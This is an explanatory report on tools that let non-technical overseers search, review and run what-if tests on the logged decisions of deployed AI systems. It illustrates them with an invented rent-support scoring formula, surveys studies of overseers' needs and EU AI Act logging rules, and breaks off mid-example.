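# Tools for overseeing deployed AI decisions: record search, individual and aggregate review, and what-if testing

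## Deployed AI decisions and the people who oversee them

Banks, employers and public authorities use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, and who is investigated. Such a system is deployed once an organisation runs it on real cases. From then on it can wrongly turn someone down, or turn down one group of people more often than another, and the error may stay hidden until somebody checks the decisions. The people responsible for checking are often caseworkers, compliance officers, regulators or ombudsmen, and few are engineers. Tools for them offer some or all of four functions: searching the record of past decisions, reviewing one decision, reviewing many decisions together, and changing the inputs to a decision to see whether the outcome changes.

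An *overseer* is a person assigned to check an AI system's decisions who can act on what they find or have others act. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, and the *decision subject* is the person a decision is about.

### How a case becomes a decision

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use "automated decision-making" to cover both systems that make decisions themselves and systems that produce information on which a person bases a decision, wholly or in part. Both kinds work in much the same way. The deployer collects inputs about the case from a form, a database or a recording. A model, which is a rule for turning inputs into an output, calculates a score. In a machine-learning system, a computer has fitted that rule to past cases. A threshold converts the score into an outcome, which a person in some organisations then approves or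 overrides.

Take a city that scores applications for rent support. The city is invented, and its formula is simpler than the systems in real use:

> score = 50 + 2 × years at current address (at most 10 years count) + 10 if the applicant has a permanent work contract − 5 × missed rent payments in the past year

The city approves applications that score 60 or more. One applicant has spent 2 years at the current address, has no permanent contract and missed 1 payment. The applicant's score is 50 + 4 + 0 − 5 = 49, so the city refuses the application.

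*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic case, a hiring system in which applicants film themselves answering interview questions. One module transcribes the speech. Another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the rating to choose whom to invite to an interview in person but may ignore it, so the decision rests on the manager's judgement rather than on a threshold, as in the rent office. The system's weak point comes before the rating step. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English. These errors can lower their ratings even if the rating module is working as its designers intended.

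### Who oversees, and with what powers

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. Their definition requires both monitoring and intervention. Overseers differ mostly in how they intervene.

Inside the organisation, a caseworker or hiring manager can usually do no more than set aside the system's output for the person whose file is open. A technician who monitors overall performance can stop the system. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, compliance officers have the widest powers. They can demand evidence, order corrections, and suspend a system or a member of staff.

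Overseers outside the organisation that uses the system have more varied powers. Cobbe and colleagues borrow a list from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who distinguished accountability to elected representatives, to courts, to auditors and regulators, to professional peers, and to civil society and individuals. Each wants a different account of the same decision. An English court reviewing a public body, for instance, generally examines whether the process was lawful rather than whether the outcome was right. It checks whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and avoided even the appearance of bias. A tenant's adviser cares about the outcome but can only press someone else to reconsider it. Overseers may also find it hard to get the facts. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who asked how an automated system calculated rental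 subsidies and got no answer, because the system belonged to an outside supplier and was protected by intellectual property rights.

The law sets some of these powers. Under the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 26*), deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's high-risk category includes many uses in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 77 of the *EU AI Act*, as first adopted, also gave public authorities that protect fundamental rights the power to request and access any documentation the Act requires, when they need it to fulfil their mandates.

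That text has since changed. The EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the amending regulation. A month earlier, the digital rights network EDRi concluded in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the package weakens or complicates oversight under Article 77. EDRi is a campaigning body, but a regulator planning to rely on the article would do well to check the new wording. The package also delays the start of the high-risk duties, to as late as 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so the obligation in Article 26 does not yet apply.

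When researchers ask, members of the public tend to want overseers from outside the organisation. For *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 people on a Scottish system that predicts emergency hospital admissions. The participants sketched 17 kinds of auditor, and most of the people they wanted involved were external. Twelve people are too few to show what the public would want, but their lists show how many kinds of people might use an oversight tool.

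### Four functions and the questions they answer

All four functions depend on the records the deployer has kept. A *decision record* stores the inputs, output, system version, and time of one decision, along with anything a human did. The *decision log* is the full collection of these records, which some laws require deployers to keep.

*Record search* lists the cases that match an overseer's criteria, without evaluating them. An overseer in the rent office might want every refusal from March with a score between 55 and 59, or the file of a tenant who has complained. A search can't find cases where caseworkers overrode the system unless they recorded the overrides.

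In *individual review*, an overseer examines a single decision to judge whether it was correct and whether the city made it properly. A decision can have the correct outcome and still be made improperly. Suppose the applicant's missed payment turns out to be a bank's mistake. The corrected score is 54, still short of 60, so the refusal stands, and a reviewer who compared only the outcomes would find nothing wrong. But the city relied on something untrue, and English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues summarise it, does not let decision-makers rely on relevant information that is factually inaccurate.

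In *aggregate review*, reviewers examine many decisions together to look for patterns. The formula favors people who haven't moved recently, so one refusal letter to a tenant who moved last year looks like the rule working normally. A year of refusals might show that a large share went to people who had moved to flee violence at home, which nobody could have learned from a single file. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) similarly argues that individual reports from the public about AI systems bring harms to light, but that somebody has to aggregate them before anyone can act on them. This applies fairly well to decision logs, though a log also includes the cases nobody complained about.

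To find out what would have changed a decision, the overseer runs a *what-if test*, re-running the system on the same case with one or more inputs changed and comparing the outcomes. If the refused applicant had a permanent contract, the score would rise to 59, which is still too low for approval. Adding a clean payment record brings the score to 64 and changes the refusal to an approval. Such a change of outcome is called a *flip*. The city could use it to write a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different outcome: "With a permanent contract and no missed payments, you would have qualified."

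One tool can combine several of these functions. The prototype for credit decisions in *I think this is fair* (2025) let people examine how a chosen feature, such as a protected one, related to results for whole groups. They could then switch to a view of counterfactual fairness, the idea that changing a feature such as the applicant's sex should not change the decision. This view showed examples of individuals for whom it did.

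Testing before release can use some of the same measures, but testers try the model on cases assembled in advance. They may find the rent formula sound on 500 old files, and then a new clerk starts entering late payments as missed ones. Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what happens in use because daily practice tends to drift away from the written workflow and the specification. The model can also get worse with no change to its code, as the people or circumstances it is applied to come to differ from those in its training data.

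Reading the code is also not enough for oversight. Anyone can read the rent formula and check its arithmetic, but the formula doesn't show whether the applicant really missed a payment, who the refused applicants are, or whether caseworkers ever depart from the score. It does let an overseer calculate how a different input would change the result. With a model that has thousands of fitted numbers, the overseer has to run the system to find that out.

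Cobbe and colleagues go further and argue that a reviewer can often judge a decision without understanding how the model works. To check whether the decision rested on relevant factors, the reviewer looks at the factors the designer chose, the training data, and the inputs and output for this case. They accept that explanations of a model's behaviour help with some tasks, such as engineering the model. Their argument is legal and conceptual, and they ran no trial comparing reviewers who had good records with reviewers who had good explanations. The argument is strongest for faults outside the model, like the clerk's. If a model has picked up an irrelevant factor from its training data, records of inputs and outputs may raise suspicion, but someone will probably still have to probe the model to confirm it.

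### Three layers of oversight

A caseworker with an applicant waiting cannot use a tool in the same way as an analyst with a year of data. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, a person monitors outputs as they arrive and stops, changes or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. *Systemic oversight* takes place over days or weeks and deals with the whole setup, by retraining or redesigning the system or by changing the task and the people around it. *Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts.

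The framework does not hand out the four functions among these layers. Applied to the rent office, it suggests roughly this division:

| Layer | Overseer in the rent office | What they can do | Functions they use most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker who signs off each decision | Override one outcome before the letter goes out | Individual review, with a quick what-if test |
| Systemic | Analyst who follows results month by month | Stop or redesign the scoring, change office procedure | Record search, aggregate review, what-if tests across many cases |
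| Compliance | Compliance officer | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend the system | Record search, aggregate review, individual review of complaints and samples |

The air traffic control example supports the middle row. For the systemic layer, Gaube and colleagues list logs that nobody can alter, tools for aggregating data on individual flights and playing back incidents, and counterfactual predictions. Real-time overseers are short of time. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues warn that errors may go unseen because so many people apply and the manager has so little time for each. A function that takes ten minutes per case is therefore of little use to that manager.

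The systemic and compliance layers are less distinct than they appear in the table. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but the compliance officers in their air traffic example also carry out scheduled audits and respond to incidents afterward. The two layers are easier to tell apart by purpose than by timing, since the analyst wants the system to work well and the compliance officer wants it to meet its obligations. Regulators and courts mostly belong to the wider structure of risk control around all three layers.

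The same what-if test can serve more than one layer of oversight. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a tool with two modes for auditing systems that screen job applicants. The inline mode, which suits the caseworker, checks each decision as the system makes it and sends flagged ones to a human before any rejection becomes final. The batch mode, which suits the analyst or compliance officer, checks a whole period's decisions and produces the group-level report that regulation requires, along with a ranked list of flagged cases and their explanations. Each mode requires two queries to the system per decision.

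Oversight depends heavily on what people in each layer report to the others. A caseworker who notices a late payment entered as a missed one can correct that file, but other files with the same mistake are someone else's responsibility. The analyst will learn of the wider problem only if the caseworker reports the error and the analyst can search for others like it. Gaube and colleagues include such reports in their framework. They also define overseers by role, so one person may fill two roles. When they completed their documentation template for the hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

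Gaube and colleagues completed the template on paper for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercises show that the framework helps people find gaps in a plan. They did not measure whether harm became less likely and less severe, which is the researchers' own standard for effective oversight. The researchers also note that an organisation can make a person responsible for a system's decisions without giving that person the means to change them, which creates an illusion of control.

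## What overseers without technical training ask for

Researchers have asked several groups of prospective overseers what they would need to check an AI system. The studies are small, with 4 to 35 participants each, and rely on workshops, interviews and set tasks rather than on oversight in daily use. Most participants were close to the role of either caseworker or decision subject. Compliance officers and regulators appear less often.

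### Finding the cases worth checking

People who start overseeing a task they used to do themselves tend to keep doing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports this among 12 people who had experience marking student work. Six were computer science students and six were psychologists, so half had technical training. Like a caseworker, they all knew the job that the AI system had taken over. Each received two university exercises with 41 answers each, a sample solution, and the marks an AI model had given. They had 20 minutes to check the marks, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

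Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the model's. Members of all four groups later said this was inefficient and that they could not have got through all the answers that way.

In a second session, each group designed its ideal screen on paper, and all four added a way to group, filter or sort the answers. They wanted to look first at unusual answers and at those given no marks or full marks, where they expected the model to do worse. Some also wanted to see the students just below the pass mark, or the answers the model was least confident about. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons beside each answer and kept only a button for finishing the task, to remind themselves that they were overseeing rather than marking.

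Faas and colleagues sorted the requests under four headings: a clear idea of their role, insight into what the AI system does well and how it reaches a result, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and with the AI system. The first two seem to depend on each other. One psychologist found it hard to concentrate on overseeing a system the group knew so little about. To understand the system better, participants asked it to show confidence scores and highlight the passages that decided a mark.

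Some requests went beyond single answers. Participants proposed a display of the distribution of marks across the class, and one group wanted to give the model new instructions and have it mark again, instead of correcting marks by hand. With both features on one screen, an overseer could immediately see how the new instructions changed everyone's marks. This is close to a what-if test, except that the overseer changes the marking instructions, not the students' answers.

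### Asking what the system would do with one person's case

People affected by decisions start with different questions. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half were personnel counsellors and current or former job-seekers, who discussed an algorithm that a company had built for Austria's public employment service to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The service never put it into live use. The other half were mostly retired people, plus two care workers and a doctor, who discussed a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls.

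Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system and could first question the researcher for 30 minutes. For the first 15 minutes, they asked whatever came to mind. The researcher then gave them a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers, and they kept asking questions.

Schmude and colleagues counted 187 questions about the system's specifications, such as its inputs, outputs and errors, 89 about its use, 69 about its background and purpose, and 43 about its data. These totals overstate the interest in technical detail, because participants asked many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, only after seeing the list. Before that, they tended to ask what the system was for and how people would use it. One job-seeker wanted the results of any analysis and asked about a right of appeal. A counsellor asked what options there were for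 correction.

Six questions took the form "How would the system handle this case?", and several participants had their own case in mind. The researcher could only explain from public documents, whereas a tool that runs the system on a case the user chooses could show this directly. Several participants also said they would feel surer of their vote if they saw the system in practice.

A counsellor asked what the input "regional labour market" meant. The researcher explained that it was intended to show how many jobs were available but also stood in for the job-seeker's place of residence, and the counsellor called that quite discriminatory. This exchange bears on how a tool should display a decision record, because a screen that listed only the input's name would have given the counsellor no reason to object.

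Schmude and colleagues' participants were deciding whether a system should exist, so they probably asked more questions about its purpose than a caseworker reviewing a case would. The questions also changed with the application. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked.

Teachers in Hawaiʻi wanted to know where an answer came from. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports on four workshops with 22 public school educators who worried that generative AI, which produces text and images on request, would misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Some of the tools they imagined would trace the genealogy of knowledge. Lesson material is very different from a rent decision, but a caseworker has a similar question about each input, such as who recorded a missed payment and from what document.

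### Naming harms and measuring them

Seeing that a system could hurt people is easier than working out how to measure the harm. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) describes design workshops on two health-related applications, held with people who had no AI expertise. One was the Scottish system for predicting hospital admissions that the same project had used in its 2025 workshops. The other was a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their carers. The 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). They had to identify each application's possible impacts, decide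 how to measure them, and suggest how a tool might help.

Participants did well at the first task. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues report that participants gave examples of impacts that existing taxonomies of AI risks and harms do not cover. The second task daunted them, but they responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of measures others had used.

The rent office example shows why the second task is harder. A tenant's adviser may realise at once that the formula counts against people who have fled domestic violence. To turn that into a measure, somebody has to decide how to identify those people in the log, which other people's refusals to compare with theirs, and how large a difference should count as a problem. The adviser's experience helps with the first decision but much less with the other two.

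Participants also wanted an audit to record benefits as well as harms, and wanted to be told plainly what the application was for and who was running the audit. They felt constrained by having to mark each aspect as a pass or a fail, and suggested a third option for impacts that fit neither. One reason for such an option comes from *Beyond Bias Detection*, a paper on community auditors of public-sector AI, which describes effective auditing as bringing out tensions between values that a list of technical flaws would miss. For example, an honest auditor might be unable to choose either grade for an application that finds more patients at risk but also worries more patients needlessly.

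### What professional auditors were missing

Professional AI auditors have also struggled to find the tools they need. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and tool builders at 24 organisations and classified 390 tools, including frameworks and written resources as well as software. The interviewees came from engineering, law, journalism, advocacy, policy and academia.

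Ojewale and colleagues sorted 390 tools into seven stages of an audit. Many were for evaluating systems and managing standards. Far fewer were for discovering harms (45 tools), communicating results or pressing for changes. Practitioners often adapted an existing tool or built their own, and they struggled to obtain sound, uncompromised data and to apply consistent standards. The researchers also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which only 7 percent used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

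This count is dated. Ojewale and colleagues stopped collecting tools in September 2023, and almost all the tools were in English and from Western organisations. Newer work addresses some of the gaps. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a workflow and platform that let ordinary users audit generative AI and give developers findings they can act on. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) also studies how results are handed over. Its researchers showed records from earlier audits to four practitioners who evaluate AI in e-commerce, and examined what else they needed to know before acting on a finding. Neither paper repeats the count, so they don't show whether evaluation tools still dominate.

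### Two designs

In February 2026 a British research project released a free tool built around the needs of non-experts. The project is called Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies, or PHAWM, and the tool is the PHAWM workbench. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and others who ran the workshops on the two health applications belong to the project. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes an audit in four stages:

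1. The person who starts the audit, whom the project calls the instigator, describes the AI system in non-technical language, with guidance from the tool.
2. The instigator invites participants, including users of the system and people affected by its decisions.
3. Each participant names possible positive and negative impacts, creates measures for them with the tool's help, and assesses the system against those measures. The system passes or fails on the criteria that participant has set.
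4. The instigator collects the results, identifies areas of concern and can draw up a plan of action.

For the rent office, the housing department might be the instigator and the tenant's adviser one of the participants. At the third stage, the adviser would get help turning a concern like "this will hurt people who have fled violence" into a measure the city could calculate, a step that workshop participants found hard. The department could also run the audit before buying a scoring system from a supplier.

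The workbench only partly meets the stated needs. Workshop participants had asked for a third option besides pass and fail, but the tool, as the university described it at launch, gives only a pass or a fail. The team says it continues to refine the tool. Participants also depend on the instigator, who chooses whom to invite and what to do about the findings. The four stages lead to a judgement on the AI application as a whole, so a caseworker with one disputed refusal would still need that applicant's file and some way to test it.

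*Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, by O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, presents a companion methodology that helps participants choose their approach, using a clickable diagram with definitions of technical words. The user first chooses between predictive systems, such as the rent score, and generative ones. The next choice depends on how much of the system the auditor can access, graded as transparent, translucent or opaque. A tenant's adviser who can see only refusal letters, for example, cannot follow the same steps as an analyst with the whole log. O'Hara and colleagues say the framework is in its early stages, with testing across different fields still to come.

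HADA, a design from 2025, gives each role in a bank its own access rights. In the rent office, a similar arrangement might let a caseworker open their assigned files and try out different inputs without altering the stored decision. A compliance officer might be able to read the whole log but not change it, and an applicant might see only their own record.

A log of rent applications is full of private information, and not everyone who asks to search it should be able to. Access rights solve this problem, which the workshops hardly touched, but they do not help people decide what to look for. An organisation could sensibly use access rights to set limits for each role and prompts like the workbench's to guide people within those limits.

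### Roles and functions

The table below lists what people in four roles would need to search, see, compare and change. "Evidence" means people in a similar position asked for something similar or reported lacking it. "Inference" means the entry follows from the role's duties and no study here tested it. The study participants match the roles only loosely. People who marked exams and job counsellors stand in for caseworkers, and professional auditors stand in for compliance officers and regulators.

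| Role | Search | See | Compare | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Evidence from Faas and colleagues: borderline, extreme and low-confidence cases | Evidence from Faas and colleagues and Schmude and colleagues: how the system reached its output, what each input means, what the caseworker is responsible for | Evidence from Faas and colleagues: the spread of outcomes across all cases | Evidence from Faas and colleagues: the system's instructions, with the effect on all cases. Inference: one applicant's inputs |
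| Compliance officer | Inference: overrides, complaints, and every decision from a given period | Evidence from Ojewale and colleagues: sound, uncompromised data | Evidence from Ojewale and colleagues: results against a consistent standard | Inference: one sensitive input, across many cases |
| Regulator | Inference: cases that resemble a complaint | Evidence from Ojewale and colleagues: sound, uncompromised data | Inference: outcomes for different groups, and at different deployers | Inference: test cases of the regulator's own, run on the deployed system |
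| Decision subject | Inference: their own record | Evidence from Schmude and colleagues: the system's purpose, their own result, how to appeal | Evidence from Di Campli San Vito and colleagues: benefits and harms, with help in measuring them | Evidence from Schmude and colleagues: what the system would do with their own case |

Ten of the sixteen cells have some supporting evidence, but it is uneven. For searching, only the caseworker's cell has any. The regulator's row has the weakest evidence. About ten of Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees worked for government agencies, but nearly all of them took part in a single group interview, and the findings do not separate their needs from those of other auditors. Di Campli San Vito (2025) lists regulators among the people the PHAWM project is designing for, but the 17 participants in the project's later workshops were patient representatives,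 teachers and parents. A supplier building for regulators therefore has little guidance beyond the regulators' legal duties.

### Whether to build what people ask for

What people say they need can be a poor guide to which tools are useful. They may ask for what is pleasant or what someone has just shown them, and they are unlikely to ask for a tool they do not know exists.

The marking workshops give this worry some support. One group designed a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance, and another designed a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer came up. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI system may make overseers more biased. Some participants wanted to check whichever answers were quickest or most fun, which is a poor way to find errors. One concentrated on answers with full marks, thought this was most efficient, and felt bad about taking marks away from students.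 A tool designed around what overseers find rewarding could lead them to look for wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals.

Researchers also influence the answers they get. In Hawaiʻi, facilitators gave examples of what auditing tools take in and produce before the teachers sketched their own tools, and those examples may have influenced the sketches. In Schmude and colleagues' study, the developers' list changed what participants asked about. Some participants felt they were missing information but could not say what it was. Others wanted someone else to make the judgement, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?"

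Participants' sense of being well informed is also not enough to judge whether the question sessions worked. Afterwards, nine participants were more confident in their vote, which on its own would have suggested a clear success. But only four rated their understanding of the system higher than before, and six rated it lower. The lower ratings may be a good sign, since people who learn more sometimes discover how much they had missed.

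The objection is much weaker when people have tried the task before they describe their needs. If a designer had asked the participants what they wanted before the marking workshops, the result might have been a faster screen for marking. After trying the task for 20 minutes, they asked for filters, and two groups removed the buttons that encouraged them to judge every answer. Most projects give participants little chance to change their minds in this way. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) observe in *Participatory AI & Social Justice* that participation in AI design tends to be short-term and consultative.

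People are also better at identifying problems than solutions. Someone who can't design a screen can still point out an impact that the standard taxonomies omit, and designers have few other ways to learn about such impacts. To find out whether a particular screen helps overseers catch more errors, designers need to watch people use it and measure the results.

Samples this small can show that a need exists but not how common it is. All four marking groups fell back into marking, which makes the habit worth designing against, but an employer cannot estimate from 12 people what share of its caseworkers will do the same. The participants also worked for 20 minutes with no real consequences. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that months of the same work may reveal other needs.

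Schmude and colleagues defend their sample size by citing research that found 16 to 24 interviews are needed to capture the main themes. But they split their 24 interviews evenly between two applications, and participants asked very different questions about each. Job-seekers and counsellors asked 28 of the 31 questions about which inputs the system considers, while the wristband group asked 30 of the 31 questions about practical operation, such as charging and waterproofing. People interviewed about a third application, such as a rent score, would probably raise needs that neither group mentioned.

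## Decision records and how to search them

A tool can list borderline cases or show where an input came from only if the deployer stored that information at the time of the decision. Deployers often fail to store it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor logging and incomplete documentation among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI, and adds that people in the industry tend to treat documentation as optional.

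### The fields of a decision record

For the refused applicant in the rent office, a full record might look like this:

| Field | In the rent office | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The landlord's payment ledger and the application form | Whether the applicant really missed a payment |
| Inputs as the model received them | 2 years, no permanent contract, 1 missed payment | Whether the facts reached the model correctly, and what to enter in a replay |
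| Output | A score of 49 | How far short the applicant fell |
| Threshold | 60 | Why this score led to a refusal |
| System version | Version 3 of the formula | Which rule produced the score, if the city has since changed it |
| Time | 14 March, 10:32 | Whether a faulty update or a bad batch of data affected this case |
| Human action and reason | A caseworker confirmed the refusal and entered no reason | Whether a person considered the case, and why they agreed or disagreed with the score |
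| Later outcome | The applicant appealed in April and won | Whether the decision held up |

Reviewers need both of the first two fields to catch some data-entry errors, although the fields look so similar that a deployer might drop one to save space. Suppose the ledger shows a payment that arrived four days late, and a clerk entered it as missed. A reviewer who has only the inputs sees one missed payment, checks the arithmetic and finds nothing wrong. With only the ledger, the reviewer sees that the payment was late but can't tell that the model received it as missed.

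If the source data behind a decision can change, the deployer needs to keep a copy of it or use a database that preserves old versions. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a record that holds an identifier for the input, the model version, the probabilities the model calculated, the threshold and the final label. If the identifier points to a live database, somebody who opens the record in June will see the tenant's details as of June, perhaps with the error already corrected.

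The threshold also needs its own field. The model in Chandrasekaran's paper answers yes, no or "to be decided", and its operator can change the thresholds without changing the model. Suppose the rent office refuses an applicant with 57 points in March, lowers its threshold from 60 to 55 in April, and then approves an identical applicant. Both records show the same system version and score. If they omit the threshold, a reviewer would probably suspect a caseworker of favouritism.

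The last two fields are the hardest to fill. Software can record the time of a click, but a person has to type in the reason, so that field will often be empty or contain a single word. Later outcomes are also more likely to reveal a wrongful approval than a wrongful refusal, which the office learns about mainly when the applicant appeals. The problem is worse for lenders, because an applicant who was refused a loan has no chance to repay it. A low number of known errors among refusals is therefore weak evidence that the refusals were right.

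### Records from a system and records about it

Everything in the table comes from the system as it runs. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) call these records *from* a system and distinguish them from records *about* it, which cover how an organisation commissioned, built, deployed and monitored the system. Records about a system include risk assessments, test results, descriptions of the training data and staff manuals. If a tenant's adviser asks why the threshold is 60 rather than 55, the answer would be in the minutes of the meeting where someone chose it, if minutes were taken, because the city's log of refusals doesn't record the reason for the threshold.

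Cobbe and colleagues bring the two kinds together in what they call *reviewability*. A decision process is reviewable if the organisation keeps technical and organisational records at every stage, so that others can assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. They divide the process into four stages:

1. Commissioning, which includes defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and buying from suppliers.
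2. Model building, from collecting data to testing.
3. Decision-making, which covers deployment, daily use and the consequences of each decision.
4. Investigation, which covers audits and the disclosure of records to others.

Within each stage, the organisation looks for the points where a person decides something or software processes data, and considers what to record there. The framework grew out of English administrative law and shares its focus on process, which is why it covers commissioning and investigation. Descriptions of machine learning usually leave these out.

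Cobbe and colleagues set four tests for a record: it should be relevant to the people likely to ask for an account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to how much those people need to know, and comprehensible to them. They do not want organisations to record everything, which takes vast storage and can bury the useful facts. But partial records can mislead people about the cause of an error. If the rent office logs scores but not data entry, every error will look like a fault in the formula.

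The framework's weak point is that the deployer judges what is relevant and proportionate to record, and will later have to answer for what the records show. Cobbe and colleagues see a role for oversight bodies in defining what reviewability means in practice, but their paper leaves the contents of a record to be settled case by case. They also warn that records can fall short through what they call unwitting opacity, when the people who design and run a system do not realise that anyone will need to know how the office organised its work.

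### When a language model or an agent decides

Suppose the city replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole application, looks up the city's rules and drafts a decision. The three inputs in the old record no longer describe what the model received. The new record needs the full prompt, including the city's standing instructions, and the rulebook passages the system retrieved, as worded that day. It also needs the model's exact version and settings and its complete answer. Any reasons the model writes belong in the record as part of its output, but they may not describe what produced the decision.

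An *agent* is a system in which a language model works through several steps and uses other software. An agent's record should include every tool call, meaning which tool the agent used, what it sent and what came back. The rent office's agent, for example, might query a payment register and receive the history of another tenant with the same name. The final letter would read well, so a reviewer could find the mix-up only by checking the stored result of that query.

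Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a record for systems that choose among several ways of reaching a goal. This "decision artifact" contains the goal, the policy versions that applied, the circumstances at the time, all the options considered, the plan selected, the options rejected and why each was rejected, and the rationale. Chernov compared it with an ordinary log on ten decisions. Each was a choice between two software configurations, one of which broke a published policy for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. The log came from a checker that receives one configuration at a time and accepts or rejects it.

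Chernov asked six questions of each record:

- Did the system admit the request?
- Which option did it use?
- What else did it consider?
- Why did it reject each alternative?
- Was there an alternative that complied with the policy?
- Can someone re-derive the decision from the record and check it?

The decision artifact answered all six. The log answered two, the first and the fourth.

The gap is real, but the comparison more or less guaranteed it, because a checker that sees only one proposal cannot log the alternatives, and because Chernov, the sole author, wrote the questions. In the artifact that the paper shows in detail, the prototype recorded three of the seven parts fully and three partly, and it left out the circumstances altogether. It still scored six out of six, so the questions did not depend on the missing parts. An overseer of decisions about people would surely ask some questions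 that do, such as what information the system had about the applicant.

The sixth question calls for the same caution. Using only the artifact, Chernov re-derived all ten decisions by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy check. This confirms only that the record is internally consistent. If the rent office's agent had stored another tenant's payment history, the check would still succeed, because the wrong history would lead to the recorded refusal every time.

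### What the law requires

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the text of the EU AI Act's main rule on logging. High-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and unplanned major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, suggests that a log of each use of the model can serve all of these purposes, since it helps trace the inputs behind unwanted behaviour and shows when the system's performance or its cases start to drift.

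Article 12 lists minimum record contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, presents nearly the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system. For a rent office, that list includes a reference database the office does not have and omits the score, the threshold and the caseworker's reason.

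Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. If the provider runs the system on its own computers, however, the deployer may have no logs under its control.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Omnibus, postponed the three articles without otherwise changing them. According to the National Law Review, the date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

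Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in service on the starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that begins scoring rent applications in early 2027 may not have to follow the logging rules until August 2030. A bank that deploys a credit model at the same time may never have to follow them if it doesn't significantly change the design.

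California already requires a much longer retention period for employment. Since 1 October 2025, employment discrimination regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems, including both inputs and results, for four years.

Six months is too short for much of the oversight described here. An appeal can easily take longer, and an analyst who wants to know how the rent office treated people who had recently moved needs at least a year of refusals. Deployers in the EU can keep logs longer, but they have to justify it under data protection law. It is better to base the retention period on the longest appeal and the longest comparison the overseers will need than to copy the legal minimum.

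### Filtering by field

The simplest search is a filter, which returns every record whose fields meet stated conditions. An overseer might ask for refusals in March with a score from 55 to 59. Filters are quick, and anyone who runs the same one on the same log gets the same list, which matters if a court may examine the list.

Filters work well on numbers, dates and fixed codes, but they match only what was recorded, even when it is wrong or incomplete. A search for applicants with missed payments also returns those whose late payments a clerk recorded as missed. A search for overrides omits cases where a caseworker, instead of overriding a refusal, edited the inputs until the score passed 60. In many databases, a search for records where the override field is "no" omits every record where the field was left blank, and the overseer gets no warning.

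### Finding similar cases

An overseer who doubts a refusal may want to see how the office treated people in similar positions. A search for identical inputs might find nothing, so the tool needs a *distance measure*, a formula that turns the differences between two cases into one number. The tool calculates the distance from the doubtful case to every other case and lists the nearest first.

One simple measure divides each difference by the largest difference possible, so that years and payments count on the same scale. If the formula counts at most 10 years at an address and nobody in the log has missed more than 4 payments, the distance is:

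> distance = difference in years ÷ 10 + difference in contract (0 or 1) + difference in missed payments ÷ 4

Take three other applicants from the same log:

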